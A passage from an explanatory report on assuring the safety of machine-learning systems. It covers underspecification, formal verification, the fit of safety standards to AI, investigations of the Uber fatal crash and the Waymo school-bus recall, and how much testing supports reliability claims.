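D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system designed for real use. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only random choices in the final stage. The versions' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions also had similar confidence levels on images from familiar cameras but clearly different levels on images from the new one.

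Underspecification is a different problem from training data that favor a shortcut. If the vest were the best available cue in the training pictures, every copy of a network would tend to learn it and miss the same visitors. The copies diverge when the training data don't determine which cue a network learns. Developers may then be able to find a model that behaves well in difficult conditions without losing accuracy in ordinary ones, but they have to know what the difficult conditions are and test for them explicitly.

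These networks are from 2020, and later models have trained on far more data. The comparison with BiT suggests that more data improves average accuracy without reliably making a model's copies behave alike. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, and its copies varied less on pixelated pictures. But they varied more on pictures with altered contrast and on ObjectNet, even though they shared most of their training. In 2025, the National Academies committee still listed spurious correlations and changes in the distribution of inputs among the failures engineers have to test for.

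### What formal verification can prove

Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs. In formal verification of a neural network, a program tries to prove that every input in a specified set produces an output with a specified property.

Suppose a toy network detects people from the brightness of two patches of a picture, a and b, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates h = max(0, a − b) and then a score of 2h − 0.1, and it reports a person if the score is above zero. In one test picture, a is 0.5 and b is 0.2, so the score is 0.5. Engineers want to know whether changing each brightness by up to 0.1 could make the network miss the person. With these changes, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, so h lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the score between 0.1 and 0.9. The score is always above zero, which proves that no such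 change can cause a miss.

If the brightness can change by up to 0.2, the lowest possible score is −0.1, which occurs when a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. The engineers now have a specific input on which the network fails. They learn far more from either result than from a passed test.

In a network with many layers, simple ranges like these soon become too wide to prove anything, because the calculation allows every unit to take its worst value at once, even when no real input could cause that. More exact methods split the calculation into separate cases for each unit, one where it outputs zero and one where it outputs a positive number. If 300 units could do either, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good algorithms rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but large vision networks have far more than 300 units. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025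 that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks, and that they certify robustness only against very restricted classes of change, such as pixel changes whose total size is below a set limit. Engineers still have to rely on tests for large, deep networks.

Dietterich proposes to use verification to check what a network does between its training examples. Take two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂, and let f be the network's output. The program looks for the largest value of

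| f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)) |

where α runs from 0 to 1. The expression compares the network's output at a point between the examples with a straight line between its outputs for the two. A small maximum means that the network does nothing strange in between. If the maximum is large, developers can find the right answer for the worst point, add it to the training data and retrain.

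Dietterich warns that the existing methods for solving this may not scale. Interpolating between pictures is another problem, because the midpoint between a picture of someone on the left of an aisle and one of someone on the right is a double exposure with two ghostly figures. Engineers can learn nothing from it about a person standing in the middle. Dietterich therefore wants to interpolate between meaningful descriptions of a scene, such as the positions and speeds of the people and vehicles in it.

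Engineers cannot use a program to prove that version B detects every person, because they have no mathematical specification of what a person looks like, and faster algorithms would not supply one. They can prove that small changes to a picture leave the answer the same, but that answer may be wrong.

Verification is much more promising for small networks whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. Suppose a network receives the distance to an obstacle, the truck's speed and the weight of its load, and outputs how hard to brake. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from physics and require the network to brake fully whenever the obstacle is closer than that. If they can prove that the network meets this requirement for the whole range of inputs, the proof is the same kind of evidence as a proof about version A's program. The argument most clearly fails to carry over for perception,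 where the task is hard to define.

### How the standards judged the fit

Rueß and Burton conclude that engineers cannot readily apply the automotive standard ISO 26262 or the aviation standard DO-178C to AI systems. They argue that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification before operation begins. They cite a 2018 paper by Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki on the limits of such standards. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) cites an analysis, co-written by Czarnecki, that assesses ISO 26262's requirements for software development and adapts them to machine learning.

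These assumptions are not equally important for the forklift, since Version A's safety argument works without a driver to take over. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise describes traditional safety arguments as relying on proof that a system operates deterministically. But a network whose weights no longer change can be deterministic in the ordinary sense, giving the same answer every time it receives the same picture. Engineers still cannot predict its answer for a new picture without running it. The missing specification and the open-ended surroundings are therefore more serious obstacles. A network that keeps learning in operation adds another, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

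ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), which deals with safety functions in general, observes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The verification problems it lists include the lack of a specification in advance, behaviour that engineers cannot separate into parts, and limited test coverage. These correspond closely to the difficulties with version B. According to the report, when a function rests on a known scientific relationship, developers can have a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it is compatible with safety requirements, but this is hard to show when no such relationship is known.

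TR 5469 therefore sorts AI technology into three classes. According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing techniques, can do so only partly for Class II, and cannot do so for Class III. A separate scale has six usage levels. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At level D, the AI is not part of the safety function and is separated enough not to affect it.

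The same network can have different usage levels in different designs. In version B, its output determines whether the truck stops for a person, which puts it at or near A1. If the warehouse added a laser scanner that stopped the truck regardless of the network, and used the network only to plan smoother routes, it could argue for level D. The developers of the hydrogen system made a similar choice. Their model predicts how leaking gas will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. This makes the safety argument easier, but the shutdown does not benefit from the model's predictions.

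When existing standards do not apply directly, TR 5469 recommends dividing the AI system into three stages and choosing desirable properties and acceptance criteria for each. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists questions that this raises for a neural network, including what counts as a correct output, which range of inputs to evaluate and how to tell when verification is complete. Developers can measure performance on single pixels, whole images, sequences of images or an entire dataset. Sequences are the most relevant for version B because the truck can tolerate a few misses in a row. Engineers still have to answer Mariani's questions for each application.

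KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, criticizes the classification for depending only on compliance with existing or future functional safety standards and ignoring the actual risk from the whole system and its use. Existing standards hardly cover AI, so a technology's class may reflect the state of the standards as much as the technology. A slow forklift that can barely bruise someone could also receive the same classification as a fast one that can kill.

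TR 5469 provides information for developers but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to go further, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

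Some industries have more guidance on AI than others. Thomas and Conrad report that the European railway software standard mentions AI but gives no guidance on using or certifying it. Carmakers have more, including ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. But *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) describes the existing international standards for automotive AI as general principles without detailed rules for autonomous driving. Experts from China and the United States are leading work on a new standard with numerical targets. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a maximum of one failure per 10,000 hours of operation, which developers would have to divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. At that limit, 10,000 cars each driven for an hour a day would have about one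 failure a day. The harder part is showing that a network meets its share of the target, because this requires a failure rate for every scenario, including those nobody has listed.

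## Explaining and correcting a failure after an accident

No analysis finds every way a hazard can arise in advance, so the conventional safety argument relies on its fifth premise, that engineers can explain a failure after it occurs and remove its cause. Two cases from automated driving test this premise. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators investigated why. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis were driving past stopped school buses, and a year later the regulator was still checking whether the repair had worked.

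### Root causes and the counterfactual test

In root-cause analysis, investigators work back from an accident through its causes until they reach something a designer, manager or regulator can change to prevent another accident. They build a timeline from logs, wreckage and interviews. For each factor on the timeline, they ask whether the accident would have happened without it. If not, the factor was a cause, and they then ask what produced it.

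Whether an accident would have happened without some factor depends on what would have replaced that factor. Suppose a forklift hits somebody at 3 metres a second. At 2.9 metres a second it would probably still have hit them, but at 1 metre a second it might have stopped in time. Investigators who blame the speed therefore have to say what speed would have been safe.

Testing factors one at a time can also miss causes. If the forklift's scanner and controller had both failed, repairing either one alone would not have stopped the truck, so neither failure passes the test. Investigators have to consider repairing both together. The test doesn't rank causes either. The victim's decision to come to work passes it, because the accident would not have happened otherwise, but keeping workers at home is not a practical way to make a warehouse safer.

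### The last 5.6 seconds before the Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs the software's calculations from its log. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

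| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
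| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other", so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore lost the evidence that the woman was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

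With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have avoided the collision. Three rules then limited the braking:

- The software held back emergency braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over.
- It could not decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increase the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.
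- If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The operator was looking down until about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

These rules show why investigators need to test factors together. Without the one-second delay, the third rule would still have prevented hard braking. According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If Uber had removed both rules and the car had braked at once, it would still have hit at between 30 and 35 mph, because the limits let deceleration build up only slowly. Uber later allowed deceleration to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

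### What the investigators could explain

The NTSB could explain the engineered logic in detail because Uber's engineers had written the rules for tracking and braking and could give their reasons. They had added the delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary braking. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands.

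Volvo tested that last decision by simulating the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

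Investigators could also explain much of the operator's part in the crash. The operator was streaming a television show and spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB used sight lines and braking tests to estimate that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

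Dobbe writes that investigators tend to blame whoever failed to respond in time, and recommends asking what in that person's surroundings made the error likely. Blaming only the operator for the Uber crash would have made a better operator the obvious remedy, but the NTSB also examined the conditions she worked in. People are poor at watching a system that seldom fails, yet Uber had cut the crew from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software did not include crossing there as a possible goal for a pedestrian. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

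The classifications are much harder to explain. Classifiers of this kind are normally learned models, and the NTSB gives only general reasons for the errors. It says that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, and that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The second reason explains the wrong path prediction better than the wrong classifications, because the software could classify people outside crosswalks as pedestrians and predict from their movement that they would cross. The bicycle, the woman's dark clothes and the night-time lighting are plausible causes, but the NTSB does not describe a test that changed them one at a time.

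After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But the new version kept an object's earlier positions after reclassification, allowed for people crossing anywhere, dropped the braking delay and included other changes. The rerun therefore shows that the new software handled this case, but it doesn't show which change was responsible or why the old classifier had failed.

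Uber could still make its cars safer without that answer. Software that keeps an object's earlier positions can detect that it is crossing the road even while its classification keeps changing. This repair deals with the consequences of a classification error but not its unknown cause, so the fifth premise was at best half met for the classifier itself.

### Driving models with fewer stages

Investigators could trace the failure because Uber's software worked in engineered stages and logged the result of each one. It detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and planned a response. In an end-to-end driving model, a single network takes in sensor data and produces a path or commands for steering and braking. Its intermediate numbers have no agreed meaning, so after a crash like the one in Tempe, a log of them might not show whether the network had missed the woman, expected her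 to stop or mistaken her for something harmless. Engineers would also have no tracking rule to rewrite, so repairing the network itself would mean retraining it.

Defenders of these models can reply that a counterfactual test does not need stages. If the car has recorded its sensor data and the company has kept the exact software version, engineers can replay the crash and change one thing at a time. They can remove the bicycle, brighten the woman's clothes or move her to a crosswalk. If the network brakes in time without the bicycle, the bicycle was a cause of this failure, whatever happened inside the network. This test depends on good records, and Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers may have to treat logging as a critical function in its own right.

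This is a strong reply about explanation, but replay is limited because recorded pictures show only what the cameras saw on the original drive. If the network had braked two seconds earlier, the car would have been somewhere else and the cameras would have seen something different. A simulator has to generate those pictures, so the result is only as good as the simulator. Engineers also have to guess which features to vary. They could see the changing classifications in Uber's log, but with an end-to-end model they might try fifty edits before finding one that changed the outcome.

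### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to stop. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before the one that prompted the investigation.

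Waymo's engineers found a specific explanation, which the company gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the prediction software changed.

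Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo did not state in its filing whether the prediction method was a learned model, but the repair described there was to the rule that acted on the predictions, much as Uber's repair to tracking made classification errors matter less. Waymo linked 12 citations to the problem, all from before the update was complete, and reported no collisions. It filed the recall in December. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance".

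The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 during the school year, according to The Robot Report, and said that five came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Another violation in Austin, on 12 January 2026, shows how the same hazard can arise in a different way. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, as preliminary findings, that the Waymo stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

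Waymo's explanation of the autumn violations could be entirely right without explaining this one. In a fault tree for passing a stopped school bus, the mistaken priority and the assistant's mistaken answer would be separate inputs to an OR gate, so correcting one would not prevent violations caused by the other.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. This is strong evidence that the update did not end the violations, but weak evidence about whether it reduced them, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks and the period after the update was much longer.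 If there were 20 violations in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, 60 percent would have come after the update, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change because NHTSA's total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but citations undercount violations. For example, the first known violation in Waymo's own filing, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion in its inquiry.

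### What retraining shows

Waymo could describe its repair in a sentence, but developers who retrain a network usually can't. Suppose the network in version B of the forklift, which stops only for people, fails to detect somebody crouching at a low shelf. The developers add several hundred pictures of crouching people to the training data, retrain the network and find that it now detects that person.

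The network may have learned what crouching people look like. It may instead have learned that low shelves with open boxes tend to have people beside them, or it may have fitted the new pictures closely. The picture that failed now passes in each case, so a pass shows that the outcome has changed on that picture but not whether the original cause is gone.

Retraining can also make other things worse, because every picture shares the same weights. Suppose the developers compare the two versions on 10,000 held-out pictures:

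| Misses | 9,000 people standing | 1,000 people crouching | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| After retraining | 27 | 10 | 37 |

Total misses have fallen by more than a third, but the network now misses three times as many standing people. In a warehouse where 2 percent of the people in view are crouching, the miss rate would rise from about 0.20 percent to 0.31 percent. The retrained network misses fewer people than the original only where more than about 5 percent are crouching.

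Conventional repairs can have side effects too, as Waymo's September release did. Uber's decision to drop its braking delay might have caused more false alarms. The company's evidence that it did not came from tests at 25 mph or less, but the crash happened on a road with a 45 mph limit. Still, a programmer can often read the code to see which parts of a program use a changed line. Retraining may change every weight in a network, so developers have to find the side effects by testing.

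An operator may not know that a model has been repaired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. After such an update, the operator's safety case describes a version that is no longer running.

### Testing a repair

A careful test of a retrained network would go through these steps:

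1. Keep the old version and the recorded inputs, and reproduce the failure. If the old version does not fail again on replay, a pass by the new version means little.
2. Write down the suspected cause and test it on the old version. If crouching is the cause, the old network should find the same person standing in the same place and light. If it misses them there too, the cause is something else, such as glare.
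3. Collect fresh cases of the same kind. People who did not train the new version should choose them, at other sites and with other workers, and nobody should use them for training.
4. Run both versions on all the earlier tests. Engineers should examine every case that used to pass and now fails, and compare the results for each group of people as well as the total.
5. State a bound before testing, meaning the highest failure rate that would still count as a successful repair. For example, 300 independent encounters with crouching people and no misses would support, with 95 percent confidence, only a claim that the network misses fewer than about 1 in 100.
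6. Release the new version gradually, and count the occasions on which it could have failed as well as the failures.

The third step depends on what "the same kind" means. For Waymo, it could mean cases where a car wrongly calculates that it is blocking a bus, which would test the repair to the priority rule, or it could mean any encounter with a stopped school bus. Only the broader set could include the kind of mistake that happened in January, when the car stopped correctly and then received the wrong answer. Engineers need both sets to check their explanation of the failure and to check whether the hazard remains.

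The last step would have settled much of the argument about Waymo's recall. Anyone could compare the violation rates before and after the update if they knew how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in each period.

Until the tests are complete, a company can keep its vehicles out of the conditions in which they failed. When Waymo's cars had problems around construction zones in 2026, the company restricted freeway driving until it could identify and deal with the root causes, according to NHTSA. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The forklift's operators could do the same by keeping trucks out of aisles with low shelves. That protects people while the cause is unknown, provided that the failure occurs only in those aisles.

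## What testing can establish without an explanation

Engineers can measure how often a machine fails without knowing why it fails. They run it many times in conditions like those it will be used in and count the failures. Nobody can inspect the neural network in version B of the forklift for gaps, so this count may be the main evidence that the truck stops for people often enough. Engineers have to run the test longer to show that the truck meets a stricter target.

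### How many demands a claim requires

Suppose version B fails to stop on a proportion p of demands, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−pn) and very close to it when p is small. Engineers want a test that a truck on the borderline of the target would pass at most 5 percent of the time, and a worse truck even less often:

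e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

The forklift's target is at most one failure per million demands, so the test needs about 3 million demands without a failure. At 1,000 demands a day, that takes 8.2 years.

After such a test, engineers can claim "95 percent confidence" that the truck meets its target. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this means that a truck that misses the target would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the truck has a 95 percent probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

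Many trucks that meet the target would also fail the test. The fault tree for version A gave a failure probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is low enough, but a truck with that probability has only an 11 percent chance of getting through 3 million demands without a failure. A truck that fails on average once in 10 million demands has a 74 percent chance.

If the truck fails once during the test, the condition becomes (1 + pn) × e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, and the test needs 4.74 million demands, or 13 years. With two failures it needs 6.3 million, or 17 years. These figures assume that the engineers fixed the length of the test in advance. If they plan for 3 million demands and extend the test to 4.74 million only when they see one failure, a borderline truck has two ways to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

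### Why testing alone cannot meet the strictest targets

The same formula gives the amount of testing needed for other claims. The times for cars are based on 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and the time for aircraft is based on 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

| Claim | Operation needed without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift: at most one failure to stop per million demands | 3 million demands | 8.2 years |
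| Car: at most one collision per 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | 4 months |
| Car: at most 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles | 272 million miles | 12 years |
| Airliner: at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342 years |

A collision-free trial of 11.6 million km would therefore be just long enough to support the first claim about cars. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, so the figure of 1.1 is at the low end.

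The aviation target comes from a rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the combined working lives of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that total at 100 million to a billion flights averaging 90 minutes, so the rule requires a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in Britain, argued that nobody could establish such rates by testing alone. Strigini recalls the British pair's reasoning in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a system safety mailing list. They asked how much a period of safe operation should change the probability that someone had already assigned to an accident. For the aviation target, the flying done before certification added almost no support to the earlier claim. They also thought the other evidence was too weak to make such claims plausible.

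Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the argument to driverless cars in 2016. Their best-known figure is 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years to drive. This is the distance needed to estimate a death rate to within 20 percent, which is harder than establishing the zero-failure bound. With k deaths, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly 1.96 ÷ √k, so a margin of 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

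Another post in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would already be in service, so the public would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was complete. The cars would also have to run the same software for all 14 years.

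### What the calculation assumes

The 3 million demands have to resemble the demands that the trucks will meet in service. Software engineers call the pattern of use in service the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build their estimate for an image classifier around it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and combine two numbers for each cell:

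probability of error on a random input = Σ (share of inputs in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that estimate this probability from tests that look for as many errors as possible. A team that fills its test with ladders and dark corners will find more faults, but it cannot use the raw failure count to estimate the failure rate in service.

The shares in the formula can change while the network stays the same. Suppose version B fails on one demand in 10 million in ordinary light, but on one in 10,000 when low sun shines into the camera. If glare affects one demand in 1,000, the overall failure probability is:

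0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

This is five times better than the target, and the truck has a 55 percent chance of completing the test without a failure. The warehouse then opens a loading door that faces west, and glare now affects 5 percent of demands. The failure probability rises to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, about five times the target. The fleet goes from about one failure in 14 years to about one in six and a half months.

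Engineers could have seen this weakness in the test records. About 3,000 of the 3 million demands happened in glare, and that many demands without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate in glare is below 1 in 1,000. But engineers could have counted those demands separately only if they already knew that glare matters. Burton therefore argues that an estimate becomes more trustworthy when engineers understand the causes and distribution of the errors.

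The formula also treats every demand as an independent trial. In a warehouse, the same 40 people may walk down the same aisles in the same jackets every day, and a network that recognises a worker on Monday will probably recognise the same worker on Tuesday. If the 3 million demands come in groups of 100 that are practically identical, the test contains only 30,000 independent trials and supports a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate a cautious claim from how confident assessors are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

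Someone also has to notice each failure. A truck may fail to brake for a person who steps aside in time, and nobody reports it. If people notice only one failure in ten, 3 million demands without a reported failure support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 demands, instead of one in a million.

Unnecessary stops are even harder to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or overrides it. When the monitor allows the plan, later recordings usually show whether that was right. When it overrides the plan and the car brakes, a safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They also find that records which count failures without separating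 false alarms from missed dangers can lead to far too optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

Finally, the system must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If the warehouse retrains version B every three months, each version receives about 91,000 demands, enough to support a claim of one failure in 30,000. Assessors can carry over evidence from an older version if they have grounds to believe that the new one is no worse, but after retraining they need further tests to establish this.

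Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating from a trend, such as a decline in how often a human driver has to take over, useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system in an unchanging world is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful. If a company's mileage would not support its claim even under that assumption, it will not support the claim in practice.

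### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines these earlier beliefs, called the prior, with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more detail than anyone can usually justify. When a test produces few or no failures, the invented details of the prior can determine the answer.

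Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers state only how confident they are, θ, that the failure probability is no higher than some low value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, the least favourable prior places all the confidence θ at exactly ε and all the remaining doubt just above the target p. The resulting confidence that the system meets the target is:

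θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose the forklift's engineers aimed for one failure in 10 million demands, ten times better than the target. The table shows how many failure-free demands they need for 95 percent confidence that the truck meets the target.

| Confidence before the test that the truck fails at most once in 10 million demands | Demands needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 15.6 years |
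| 50% | 3.3 million | 9 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 2.3 years |
| 95% | None | None |

Engineers who start at 90 percent need little more than a quarter of the 3 million demands. Those who start at 50 percent need slightly more than 3 million, although the comparison is loose because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. In the last row, all the confidence comes from the prior.

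A failure during the test can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Earlier versions of the method applied only to tests without failures, and Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with a few. Their version also needs a lowest believable failure probability, which might come from records of burst tyres and other mechanical failures. If that is one in a billion for the forklift, engineers who start at 90 percent and see one failure need about 7.7 million demands instead of 0.83 million. The least favourable assumption is now that a good truck would almost never fail, which makes a failure strong evidence that the truck is bad.

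The method therefore saves time only if the engineers can justify the prior. For version A, they can look at how often programs that passed similar reviews and proofs later turned out to have dangerous faults. Nobody can review the weights of version B in this way, and engineers have good reason to expect some insufficiencies because they have found them in similar networks. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the method for conventional software, warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for it.

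Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simpler parts of the vehicle, such as a separate system that brings it to a safe stop and may not need machine learning at all. Simulation and checks on the network itself could also support the prior. This approach is reasonable for a truck with such a safeguard, but most of the confidence then comes from the safeguard. For a network that works alone, high accuracy on a few thousand pictures does not justify 90 percent confidence in a failure rate of one in 10 million.

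### Releasing a system in stages

As with conventional software, a company can release a few copies first and use their record to support releasing more. Salako and Muhammad credit Peter Bishop and colleagues with a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead.

Suppose a system has completed n demands without a failure, and engineers had some confidence before the test that it contained no dangerous faults. The table shows the probability that the next stage will also pass without a failure, under the least favourable assumptions about any faults.

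| Length of the next stage | Prior confidence of 95% | Prior confidence of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of n | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Equal to n | 98.7% | 82.8% |
| Ten times n | 96.4% | 59.6% |

The stronger a company's prior, the more it can expand at each step and still expect no failure. After 100,000 failure-free demands, engineers who started at 50 percent could run the fleet for another 10,000 with at least a 97.4 percent chance of no failure. If those also passed without failure, they could repeat the calculation with 110,000 demands.

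Small stages limit how many people a hidden fault can hurt before somebody finds it, provided that the company notices the first failure and stops. They do not remove the risk of the whole programme, because exposure adds up across stages. The method also assumes that each stage resembles the ones before it, so a company cannot count early demands at full value if it moves from its easiest warehouse to harder ones or retrains the network. For version B, the prior remains the main difficulty, because confidence that the network has no dangerous faults at all is even harder to justify than confidence in a low failure rate.

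### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures may still show how close the system came to failing. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for rare, large values. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that happens once in 1,000 years by extrapolating from the largest floods on record. Koopman, Hierons and colleagues list the theory as a promising research area in their work on certifying autonomous vehicles.

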